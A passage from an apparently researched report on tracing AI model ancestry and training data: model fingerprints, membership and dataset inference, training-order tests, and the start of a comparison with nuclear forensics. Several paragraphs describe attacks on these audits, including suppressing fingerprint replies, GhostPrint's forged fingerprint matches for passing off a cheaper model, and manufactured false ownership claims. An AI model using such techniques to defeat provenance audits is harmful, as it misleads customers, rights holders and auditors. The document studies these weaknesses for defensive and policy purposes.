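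A score of 0.48 means that the lists share about 13 of 20 tokens, compared with 11 at 0.39 and 7 at 0.22. The top row shows Pythia models, which were trained on the same text but started from separate random weights. They scored as more similar than models that did inherit weights. An accuser who saw only the score could easily mistake a model trained on the same data for a stolen one.

The top two rows have only three pairs each, and the correction nearly closes the gap between them, so the table doesn't show that shared data raises scores more than shared weights do. There is better evidence that shared data alone can produce a high score. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia with models that other teams had trained on the same public collection of text, the Pile. The corrected scores, this time from the final output, were between 0.35 and 0.43, against 0.15 for models with no documented relationship,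 even when the models had a different architecture or vocabulary. Many developers use the same public text, so high scores between models that don't descend from one another should be common.

The scores behind the averages also vary widely. The 0.39 for fine-tuned models is the mean of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29. GPT-2 and OPT, which were trained separately on related text, scored 0.40. Any threshold low enough to catch all three fine-tuned models would also flag GPT-2 and OPT.

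The method is better at producing a shortlist. Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidate parents for each of five models that DeepSeek had made by further training Qwen and Llama models. The true base came first once and second four times. In two of those four cases, the model ranked above it was a chat version of the same base. But when they removed the true base from the list, another model by the same developer came first every time, so a top rank doesn't show that the true base is among the candidates.

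In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test whether a suspect model has inherited a source model's mistakes. Capable models tend to agree on right answers, so a shared wrong answer is better evidence of descent. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they select 40 that the source gets wrong. The source must choose the same wrong option by a wide margin regardless of the order of the options, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. They then ask the suspect each question with the options in four different orders. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source's.

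In one example, the chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent model on 39 of the 40 selected questions. The unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched the parent on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. On 40 questions chosen at random, the counts were 32 and 21, so most of the gap comes from how the questions were selected.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. At a threshold that gave 1% false positives, it detected 87.8% of the related pairs, while the best of four rival methods detected 19.4%. Much of that gap came from differences in prompt formatting. With plain prompts throughout, the figures were 89.8% and 81.6%. The unrelated pairs included Qwen models with similar training recipes but separate weights, so the test at least partly addressed the confusion in TokenPrint's scores. The test didn't include models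 whose makers were trying to evade detection. The questions come from a public set, MMLU, so a cheat could retrain a model to answer them all differently. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a Stemma score as the sole basis for an accusation.

### Marks inserted on purpose

A developer can also deliberately fingerprint a model by fine-tuning it, before release, to give particular responses to secret prompts called keys. To test a suspect service, the developer sends it some keys and counts the expected responses. Each response must be rare enough that unrelated models won't give it, but not so strange that learning thousands of them damages the model.

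In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) choose responses by a method they call Perinucleus sampling. They rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the top tokens that together make up 80% of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. If the key is a request for a breakfast food and the model's output is nearly always eggs, toast or porridge, the response might be "noodles", which is sensible but unusual.

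Researchers inserted 24,576 of these fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, roughly a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed, and the model lost little ability on standard tests. Later fine-tuning on other data erased some of the fingerprints. When the researchers inserted 1,024, 77% survived, and just over 60% survived when they inserted 8,192.

One reason to insert so many fingerprints is to avoid false positives. Because the developer picks each response at random from three candidates, an unrelated model should match it at most one time in three. If the developer tests M keys and claims the model when more than m responses match, the false-positive rate is at most exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²). With 10 keys and a threshold of 6 matches, that limit is 24%, which is too high to be useful. With 100 keys and a threshold of 60, it is less than one in a million.

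Another reason is that testing uses up keys. Whoever runs the suspect service sees the prompts and can block them later, so Nasery and colleagues assume that each key works only once. Their 24,576 keys would allow about 245 tests of 100 keys each.

A developer can also give each customer a copy with different keys, to find out who leaked the model. But customers who compare their copies can find and suppress any key that only one copy responds to. To prevent this, the developer can assign each key to a random selection of about a quarter of the copies, so that several colluding customers will usually have some keys in common. In tests with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, this almost always identified at least one of the three, provided there were more than 2,048 keys in total.

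*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer scheme, SimPrint, which spreads the evidence over many answers so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. SimPrint encodes a short name as 192 bits, two thirds of which are redundant. Each bit corresponds to an ordinary question with two acceptable answers. The model already gives the desired answer to about half the questions, and the developer edits the weights to change its answers to the rest. The bits come in 24 groups of eight, and the owner can still recover the name when as many as eight groups contain errors. On three models, the name survived every round of fine-tuning, merging, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and quantization in the main tests, while five older schemes often failed.

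Inserted marks can help only developers who add them before releasing a model. Zhipu, for instance, could have used one to test whether Solar Open descends from GLM-4.5-Air, but only if it had put the mark into GLM-4.5-Air before release.

### Traces of Qwen in NVIDIA's models

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fingerprints still show a model's ancestry after another company has trained it further and released it under its own name. The network equipment company Cisco and a smaller company, VAIL, published the study in August 2026. The researchers chose NVIDIA's Nemotron models because their ancestry is varied and documented, so the fingerprints could be checked against known answers. NVIDIA built some of the models on Alibaba's Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on its own.

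Cisco's tool combines five measures of the weights into one score, and the company applied it to a catalogue of 184 models. VAIL fingerprints a model's behaviour by running it on fixed input and summarising mathematically how the output depends on the input. It had fingerprints for 1,159 models. Both catalogues consist mostly of models with public weights.

For each Nemotron model, the researchers identified the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue and the 100 most similar in VAIL's, about 8% of each catalogue. They then calculated what share of these nearest neighbours were Qwen models.

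| Nemotron models by documented base | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco (weights) | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL (behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% (22 models, range 7–33%) | 28.1% (27 models, range 0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% (9 models, range 7–33%) | 20.4% (10 models, range 1–38%) |
| Llama weights | 0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models, range 0–18%) |
| All Nemotron models | 15.3% | 21.7% |
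| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Enrichment is the share of Qwen models among neighbours divided by their share in the whole catalogue, so it is 1 if Qwen models are equally common in both. For the Nemotron models built on Qwen, it was 1.74 with Cisco's method (95% interval 1.46 to 2.02) and 1.89 with VAIL's (1.53 to 2.24). For all Nemotron models together, it was 1.27 with Cisco's method, with an interval that just includes 1 (0.99 to 1.56), and 1.46 with VAIL's. Google's and Meta's models have no documented Qwen ancestry. Google's enrichment was 0.81 with Cisco's method and 1.00 with VAIL's, and Meta's was 0.30 and 0.15.

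Both methods also put the three groups in the expected order, with Qwen-based models closest to Qwen and Llama-based models furthest from it. To test whether this order could be due to chance, Chang and colleagues shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times for each method. Their reported p-values mean that no shuffle of Cisco's scores produced an ordering as strong as the real one, and only one shuffle of VAIL's did.

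This is good evidence about groups of models, but it would be a poor basis for judging a single model. By Cisco's measure, the models built on Qwen weights and those built on NVIDIA's own weights both ranged from one to five Qwen models among their 15 neighbours. By VAIL's measure, at least one model with documented Qwen weights had no Qwen neighbours, while one built on NVIDIA's own weights had 38.

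The methods' results differ most for the models that NVIDIA built on its own weights. Cisco found about as many Qwen neighbours as chance would produce, while VAIL found more. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate synthetic training data, which may have made its models behave like Qwen even though they inherited none of its weights. If so, similar behaviour was mistaken for descent, as also happens with TokenPrint's scores. But with only nine or ten models in this group, Chang and colleagues could not rule out chance or differences between the catalogues and methods.

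Two models can be similar because they share an architecture, vocabulary, dataset, teacher model or training objective, so even a weight match is not enough on its own to establish descent. The exact numbers depend on which models are in each catalogue. Several Nemotron models are close variants of one another, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the reported intervals. The groupings rely on public documentation, which may be wrong or incomplete. Even proven descent from Qwen would not show where the training data came from or whether Alibaba has access to a running copy. A government worried about Chinese control of a service would need to know who hosts and updates it.

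### False matches in a large catalogue

Chang and colleagues knew which ancestor to look for, but an investigator who doesn't know might compare a suspect model with every model in a catalogue. If the test has a 1% false-positive rate and the catalogue contains 1,000 unrelated models, it will produce about ten false matches. Even if the test also finds the true parent, about ten of the eleven matches will be wrong. With only 50 unrelated models and independent errors, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

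A stricter threshold reduces false matches, but it is hard to calibrate and misses more true parents. Cutting the expected number of false matches among 1,000 models from 10 to 0.01 requires a false-positive rate of 0.00001 per comparison. An investigator who calculates p-values by ranking the suspect against unrelated models would need 99,999 of them to get a p-value that low.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, judge all the candidates together. In their procedure, the investigator has to

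1. give the suspect and every candidate the same prompts (usually 100,000 unfinished sentences in the experiments) and measure the distance between each candidate's reply and the suspect's,
2. calculate how far each candidate's average distance is below the average for the whole pool, relative to the random variation between prompts, and note the most extreme score,
3. shuffle the distances among the candidates on every prompt, note the most extreme score again, and repeat this 1,000 times,
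4. if no more than 5% of the shuffles gave a score as extreme as the real one, move the closest candidate into the "provenance set" and repeat from step 2 with the remaining candidates, or otherwise stop.

Step 3 accounts for the size of the catalogue. With more candidates, the best score in a random shuffle tends to be more extreme, so a real candidate has to stand out more in a larger catalogue. The procedure can also return several ancestors or none. Returning none would have been useful in the attribution contest, where only one team recognised the model whose parent was not on the list.

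Qiu and colleagues built a benchmark from 455 models to test their procedure, which returns a set of suspected ancestors. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. The team also compared the procedure with methods that test each candidate separately. Those methods wrongly identified more unrelated models as ancestors as the pool of candidates grew, while the new procedure's results remained fairly stable.

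The method's "provable" guarantee is that, given enough prompts, the set should include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. The guarantee doesn't limit how many unrelated models the set also includes. The shuffling also assumes that unrelated candidates are all equally distant from the suspect. TokenPrint's results suggest that they aren't, and with 100,000 prompts even a small difference can be statistically significant. A model that only shares training data with the suspect could therefore end up in the set.

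The experiments were fairly easy in this respect, because Qiu and colleagues drew the unrelated candidates at random, and few random candidates will closely resemble the model being traced. Even so, when there was only one true parent, larger pools made the results somewhat worse, which they attribute to lookalikes such as models from the same family. Their pools had at most 100 candidates and their models at most 3 billion parameters. For a catalogue of 1,000 models, the procedure is best used to draw up a shortlist, which an investigator can then check against weights, licences and training logs.

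### Removal, forgery and false claims

Most of these tests assume that nobody is trying to cheat. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten schemes that identify a model from its replies. The host of a stolen model controls the model's output, and can often disrupt the replies that the owner is looking for while ordinary users notice little difference. The attacks hid every fingerprint in eight of the schemes, including Perinucleus sampling, which Nasery had helped to invent, and 94% in a ninth.

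The tenth scheme did better, losing 65%. It relied on a watermark, a slight statistical bias spread over many replies, so the host had no single reply to suppress. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) also reports that a watermark survived fine-tuning that erased most or all of the older key-and-response marks. SimPrint is newer than these attacks, and its main tests used standard modifications, not attacks designed to defeat it.

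A dishonest seller may instead want to create a false match, so that it can charge for access to an expensive model while running a cheaper one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) demonstrates this with GhostPrint, which trains the cheaper model to imitate the expensive one's fingerprint. GhostPrint consistently fooled four auditing methods across three families of models, and the cheaper model remained useful. The experiments did not include the largest models, but they show that a behavioural match doesn't prove a model's identity.

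Weight fingerprints can also be forged if the accuser controls part of the test. *SELF* (2025) describes a false-match attack on HuRef, a method that computes a fingerprint from a model's weights and some input text. Carefully chosen text raised the similarity between two unrelated models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B, from 28% to 95% without changing either model. The defence is to choose the input before anyone sees the results and not change it afterwards, as Wu and colleagues did with TokenPrint's prompts.

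SimPrint has a similar weakness, because a model's owner holds a secret rule for turning answers into bits. An owner who chose the rule after questioning a rival's model could make the rival's answers decode to any name. Hong and colleagues therefore require the owner to register a digest of the name and the secret rule with a trusted timestamping service before releasing the model.

A timestamp can't stop an accuser who prepares a false claim in advance. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on image classifiers in their 2024 paper *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*. Their dishonest accuser registers a set of images that will mislead almost any model, then presents a rival's mistakes on them as evidence of theft. The claim has a valid timestamp and a real match, even though the rival copied nothing. In one test, a model with a different design and different training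 data matched 94% of a false claim, compared with a realistic threshold for theft of 29%. They also made a false claim against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, which matched 68% of it, compared with a threshold of 42%.

Szyller and colleagues suggest several countermeasures, all with drawbacks. A judge could generate the test images, but would become a bottleneck if every owner had to apply before any dispute arose. The accuser could supply a cryptographic proof that the fingerprint was generated correctly, but this takes a lot of computation because the proof must also cover the model's training. The countermeasure that works against every scheme they studied is for the judge to train several independent models and reject any claim that would also identify them as copies. Training independent language models would take far more computation, but a judge could use existing models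 that nobody suspects.

### Which fingerprints survive publication

Publishing a fingerprint lets others repeat the test, but it also lets someone hiding a model's origin prepare for it. How much this matters depends on whether the test relies on a secret.

| Fingerprint | What the owner can publish | What the owner has to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, GhostSpec | The method and the results | Nothing |
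| TokenPrint | The prompts, the code and the results | Nothing |
| Stemma | The method | The 40 selected questions |
| Perinucleus sampling | The method | The keys and responses, each usable once |
| SimPrint | The method and a timestamped digest | The questions and the rule for reading the answers |

Weight fingerprints are the least risky kind to publish. If a model's weights are public, anyone can compute its fingerprint, so publishing the fingerprint reveals nothing new. A copier who knows the method can look for a disguise that it doesn't cover, but simple shuffling and rescaling won't defeat a fingerprint built from matrix products. A company that keeps its model secret would reveal slightly more by publishing a fingerprint. For example, the lists that make up a Trace fingerprint have one entry per layer, so they would show how many layers the model has.

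Wu and colleagues have released TokenPrint's prompts, code and fingerprints. This lets honest parties check one another's results, but it also lets a cheat train a model on the test's prompts. TokenPrint is still useful for models whose makers had no reason to disguise them, such as a fine-tuned model with careless documentation.

Publishing Perinucleus keys makes them almost worthless, because a host can block any key on the list. The owner therefore has to either keep the keys secret, so that nobody else can check the claim, or reveal some of them to a court or auditor and lose those for future tests. With Stemma, the owner can replace exposed questions more easily, since selecting a new set takes about four and a half minutes and doesn't change the model. But new questions from the same public source won't help against a cheat who has retrained a model on all of it, so Zhang and colleagues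 suggest mixing several sources or writing private questions.

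## How tests link a model to the data it was trained on

To find out whether a developer trained on its archive, a newspaper needs to test the model for traces of particular texts. Model fingerprints can't be used for this because they compare one model with another.

### Scoring a single text

A language model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities on the training text, so the model should give a text slightly higher probabilities if it trained on that text. Membership inference uses this effect to judge whether an item was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could work on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. The datasets included hospital discharge records, where merely being in the data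 is sensitive.

The simplest score is the text's average log-likelihood, which is the mean log-probability the model gives its tokens. This mostly measures how predictable the text is, so a standard copyright notice scores high even in a model that never trained on it, and a page of chemical names may score low in a model that did. One correction, Min-K%, averages only the least likely tokens, since almost any model can predict the easy ones. Another subtracts the text's log-likelihood under a reference model that did not train on it.

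Early results made these scores seem more accurate than they were. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2023 as members (texts in the training data) and later articles as non-members. Min-K% reached an AUC of nearly 0.7 on it, meaning that a random member outscored a random non-member about 70% of the time. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues replaced the members with older articles that the model had not trained on either. The AUC was still 0.7, so the score was detecting the age of the articles. When both groups came from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance.

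Benchmarks with better-matched groups confirm that the signal is weak. *CheckMIABench* (2026) took Pythia models from partway through training and compared texts they had already been trained on with texts used later in training. No published method had an AUC significantly above 0.5 at any size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compared 18 methods on OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), and the best had an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics data was the easiest to detect.

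The strongest attacks train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the suspect model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to test such attacks in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. With 128 reference models per attack, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, and was 0.553 for the largest, which had about a billion parameters. The attack worked better when training repeated the data. Against a 44-million-parameter model, its AUC was 0.744 after two passes through half the data, compared with 0.620 after one pass through all of it.

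### The missing comparison

To use such a score as proof, an accuser has to show that a model trained without the text would rarely score as high. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this is impossible for a commercial model. The relevant false-positive rate is the chance that the same model would score high if the developer had left the text out of its training data. Outsiders can't measure this because they don't know the rest of the training data, and even if they did, they couldn't afford to repeat the training.

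Scoring other texts that the model certainly didn't train on doesn't reliably show a test's false-positive rate for a particular text. Suppose that, because of random variation in training, a model trained without a certain article has a 50% chance of predicting it well anyway, but always predicts other unseen articles poorly. Scoring the other articles would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for this article is 50%.

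In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) built the missing comparison for a small model. AI2 publishes the data for the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's initial training, along with the random seed that set their order. The researchers paired new documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated this stage of training, replacing about 0.1% of the tokens with the chosen documents. Their reference was AI2's own model, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

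One document from each of 4,832 pairs was inserted into the training data once. Training on it raised its log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, and the AUC was only 0.767. At a threshold that flagged 1% of documents outside the training data, the test flagged 3.8% of those in it. If 0.2% of the tested documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of those flagged would be false positives.

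So even with a comparison that no real accuser could get, one document is usually too little evidence. There are exceptions. Dividing each score by an estimate of its own noise raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%. Short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were much easier to detect, at 52%, when the threshold came from other StackExchange posts. Repetition helped here too:

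| Times the model trained on the arXiv paper | Share detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The figures for repeated papers are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs. After the model was further trained into a chat assistant using AI2's official recipe, 89% of the average effect from a single exposure remained.

The experiment also revealed a source of false accusations. ArXiv papers that neither model had trained on gained 0.042 per token because the new model had trained on other arXiv papers. This is nearly twice the effect of training on a particular arXiv paper (0.023). An accuser who compared the two models without unseen papers as controls would mistake the effect of training on similar papers for evidence that the new model had trained on the paper in question.

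### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper has thousands of articles, so a test can combine weak evidence from many of them. For a paired test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of pairs needed is about ((1.645 + 0.842)/d)², where d is the average difference between the two members of a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. In Banaei and colleagues' main experiment, d was 0.71, so the formula gives 12.3, which rounds up to 13 pairs. The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the reference model.

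| Reference model | Who could have it | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical run without the documents | Nobody outside such an experiment | 0.767 | 13 |
| Same data in a different random order | Anyone with the full data, the recipe and enough computing power | 0.745 | 14 |
| Published checkpoint from before the final stage | Anyone, if the developer releases it | 0.603 | 87 |

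Dataset inference applies the same idea without a closely matched reference model. In Maini and colleagues' version, an author gives a neutral arbiter two sets of texts: a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a held-out set of the same kind, which the developer can't have used. The arbiter then

1. splits each set into halves A and B,
2. runs the A halves through the model and computes 52 membership scores for each text,
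3. fits a linear formula that combines the scores to separate suspect from held-out texts,
4. applies the formula to the B halves and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data.

Step 3 is necessary because different scores work for different kinds of text. In tests on Pythia models, the method detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile, using up to 1,000 texts from each. It raised no false alarms when both sets were held out of training. The significance threshold was a lax 0.1, but many p-values were below 10⁻³⁰.

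The held-out set has to stay secret, because if a developer also trained on it, the difference between the two sets could disappear. It also has to come from the same distribution as the suspect set, or the test may detect a difference in style. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that few authors have such a set. An author who discloses one to prove a claim can't safely use it again.

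Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts for comparison. But a final version is usually more polished than a draft, so a model may assign it a higher probability without having trained on it. Publication also changes what else is on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has pages about Harry Potter.

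Mismatched sets cause errors in practice. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a particular dataset. They applied them to 25 models and a range of datasets, including common benchmarks, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. Dataset inference was correct in 28 of 32 results on the Pile, but it wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the practice questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. The held-out set was the benchmarks' test questions, which probably differ from the practice questions in difficulty or style. Dataset inference also failed to detect a set of medical exam questions in all seven medical models that had trained on it.

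Another method generates an artificial held-out set, so the author doesn't need a real one. When the generator had 2,000 documents to learn from, a simple classifier could easily tell its text from real text, and only 12 of 32 results were correct. With nearly all the available text, 23 were correct. A negative result from such a test is hard to interpret. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes tests that are invalid, because the comparison set doesn't match, from tests that are valid but too small to detect anything.

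Zhang and colleagues recommend evidence that doesn't depend on finding a matching set afterwards. For example, a newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number, called a canary, in an article's web page. It would later compare the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to all the alternatives. If the number ranks in the top k of N possibilities, the false-positive rate is at most k/N, whatever else the model trained on. This works because the newspaper chose the number at random and nobody would quote it elsewhere. But canaries don't work for articles that developers have already collected, and a developer's data cleaning might remove them. Getting the model to reproduce a long, unpredictable passage word for word is also strong evidence, though the model may have learned the passage from a copy on another site.

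### The order of the training data

Developers shuffle their training data into a random order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses that order to test whether one model derives from another's training run. A palimpsest is a parchment that has been written over but still shows traces of the older text. Similarly, a language model retains traces of all its training examples, but later examples tend to leave stronger traces.

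Suppose Alice trains a model and suspects Bob's service runs a modified copy. She has a training transcript, which lists her training examples in the order the model trained on them. If Bob's model derives from hers, it should give slightly higher likelihoods to the examples near the end of the list.

The test assumes that Alice shuffled her data, so that every order of the examples was equally likely. If she trained in several stages, it is enough that she shuffled within the stage she tests. She can also use a random sample of the transcript instead of all of it. To get a p-value, she

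1. calculates how strongly the likelihoods under Bob's model correlate with the examples' real positions,
2. shuffles the positions at random, calculates the correlation again, and repeats this m times,
3. counts the shuffles that scored at least as high as the real order, adds 1, and divides by m + 1.

If Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run, her real order is equivalent to another random shuffle, so its correlation is equally likely to take any place among the m + 1 results. With 999 shuffles, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first, so an independent model would get a p-value of 0.001 by chance once in 1,000 tests. This holds whatever the examples are and however predictable they are, even if Bob trained his own model on the same examples in an independent random order. The test therefore avoids the main weakness of similarity fingerprints, which is that shared data can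 look like descent. It also needs no held-out set.

Alice measures the correlation with Spearman's coefficient, ρ. She ranks the examples by their log-likelihood under Bob's model, ranks them again by position, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. She doesn't need to do the shuffling, because statisticians already know how ρ behaves under random shuffles. With n examples, the quantity

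t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

closely follows a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom.

For example, if Alice tests 10,000 examples and finds a correlation of 0.06, then t = 0.06 × √(9,998/0.9964), or about 6.0. The one-sided p-value is about 10⁻⁹. Getting a p-value that low by shuffling would take about a billion shuffles. Position explains only 0.36% of the variation in the ranks, but with 10,000 examples, a correlation of this size is very unlikely to arise by chance. With 1,000 examples, the same correlation would give a t of 1.9 and a p-value of about 0.03. The correlations in the experiments were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With a correlation of 0.001, Alice would need about 36 million examples to reach a t of 6.

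She can get by with far fewer by correcting for how predictable each example is. She subtracts the log-likelihood under a reference model that had no connection with her training order, then correlates the difference with position. In one test on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, 20 million tokens gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference. The p-value fell to 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and to 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with another Pythia model of the same size, trained on almost the same data in a different order. A poor reference makes the test less sensitive, but it can't cause false alarms as long as it is independent of Alice's training order.

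### Results on Pythia and OLMo models

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that the original developers or others had fine-tuned, 29 from Pythia and 12 from OLMo. They reported p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six, though their detailed tables show seven exceptions. Four were small Pythia models. In three of these, the fine-tuning that made the trace hard to find had also badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The other three were OLMo models, and their p-values were still below 10⁻⁴. As a control, the researchers tested six models that had not trained on either of two Pythia data orders, and all the p-values were above 0.1.

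The trace that the order of training data leaves in a model can survive extensive further training. After OLMo 7B's first pass through its data, AI2 trained it on another 544 billion tokens. A test based on the order of the first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, using 64 million tokens of queries.

The test also seems to have revealed an error in a public provenance record. According to its documentation, the model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. Its likelihoods did not correlate with the order of that version (p = 0.91), but they did correlate with the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

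A low p-value shows a connection between Bob's model and Alice's transcript, but not necessarily that Bob copied her weights. If she had published the transcript, he could have trained a new model on the same examples in the same order, much as Banaei and colleagues did with AI2's data. Alice could also cheat by sorting any set of texts by the likelihood that Bob's model gives them and presenting the sorted list as her transcript, which would produce an extremely low p-value. To rule this out, she needs to have published a digest of the transcript, as a cryptographic commitment, before Bob released his model.

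### Testing text without access to the model

Sometimes Alice has only text that Bob has published, such as posts from a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues give two ways to test this text.

In the first, Alice builds an index of the short word sequences in each batch of her training data. She counts how many sequences in Bob's text match each batch, and checks whether later batches have more matches. She doesn't have to train anything, but she needs a lot of text. In a test on unmodified output from a Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. Most individual accounts have far less text than this, but a whole platform might have enough for her to estimate how much of its text comes from her model.

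In the second, Alice repeats the last part of training several times from a late checkpoint, reshuffling the data each time. She then checks whether Bob's text is more likely under her original model than under these copies. On tiny models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get an approximate p-value below 0.001 from 320 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

Retraining a large model several times is expensive, but AI2 had already released three versions of OLMo 2 7B that differed only in the order of the last 50 billion tokens. When the text came from one version and the other two were used for comparison, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. The p-values varied widely, with the middle half between 0.000001 and 0.06, partly because there were only two comparison models. The method is also easier to defeat than the test that queries Bob's model. In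 the experiments with tiny models, it lost its power once Bob had fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as Alice had used.

### What each test requires someone to disclose

| Test | Access to the suspect model | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Token probabilities | A reference model that is similar but did not train on the text |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities | Hundreds of suspect texts and a secret held-out set of the same kind |
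| Canary | Token probabilities | A random string planted before the developer collected the data |
| Training-order test | Token probabilities, or many sampled replies | The training transcript and preferably a reference model |
| Matching word sequences | None | The training transcript and a million or more tokens of output |
| Retraining in a new order | None | The training transcript, a late checkpoint and the means to retrain |

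Many commercial services return only text, but this is the easiest obstacle to overcome. A tester can give the model the start of a training example and check whether it produces the next token. In a test on OLMo 7B with 3 million examples, one reply per example gave a p-value of 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a full test of GPT-4.1 mini would have cost about $179 at May 2025 prices.

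Dataset inference can also work from text alone, but each method has its own conditions. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) fails if the developer used less than half of the suspect texts. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the dataset and looks for unusually large changes in its output, so the service must let customers fine-tune the model.

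The transcript is much harder to get, because only the developer has it and publishing it would reveal every source. The training-order test is therefore useful to a developer who wants to know whether others have copied its model, but a newspaper, an author or a regulator can't use it without the developer's cooperation. Outsiders also can't run the strongest membership tests, because they can't train a close reference model without the developer's data and recipe. This is why most of the evidence here comes from Pythia and OLMo, whose developers published their data and recipes.

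As a compromise, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of the transcript, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles, so that an outside auditor could run the test without learning what else the developer used. In the Solar Open dispute, this could have shown that the released model came from the training run whose logs Upstage presented. It would not have shown that the run started from random weights, because a model that began as GLM-4.5-Air and then trained on Upstage's data would carry the same trace. Testing whether the model began as GLM-4.5-Air would require Zhipu's transcript.

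A partial transcript also can't show that a list of sources is complete. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checking that a developer used the data it disclosed from checking that it disclosed all the data it used. The training-order test can help only with the first check, because leaving a shard of pirated books out of the transcript doesn't change the relative order of the remaining examples.

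## How nuclear forensics compares samples and restricts its reference data

The most reliable test of a model's descent needs a training transcript, which developers normally keep private. Investigators of smuggled nuclear material have a similar problem. A laboratory can measure seized uranium in great detail, but it can learn little about where the uranium came from without comparing the results with measurements of samples of known origin. Governments and companies hold most of this reference data and keep much of it secret.

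### What investigators measure

A material signature is one or more measurable characteristics that help show where nuclear material came from and what people did to it. Useful characteristics include impurities, chemical form, physical dimensions and the proportions of different isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses). *Development of a National Nuclear Forensics Library*, a 2018 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), rates how well each characteristic distinguishes materials with different histories.

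The best characteristics for comparing samples depend on the stage of production. For uranium ore, the IAEA gives high ratings to trace elements and to the stable isotopes of elements such as lead and strontium, which vary with the local geology. It rates uranium's own isotopes low because natural uranium has nearly the same mix of them everywhere. They become more useful after a plant enriches the uranium (raises the share of uranium-235) or a reactor uses it as fuel, because both processes change the mix.

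The IAEA assumes that each batch of material has unique signatures. But a laboratory can't always measure them precisely enough to tell two batches apart, especially from a tiny sample. For a state that has only a few hospital and industrial radiation sources, a list of serial numbers may be enough.

### The national library and its three comparisons

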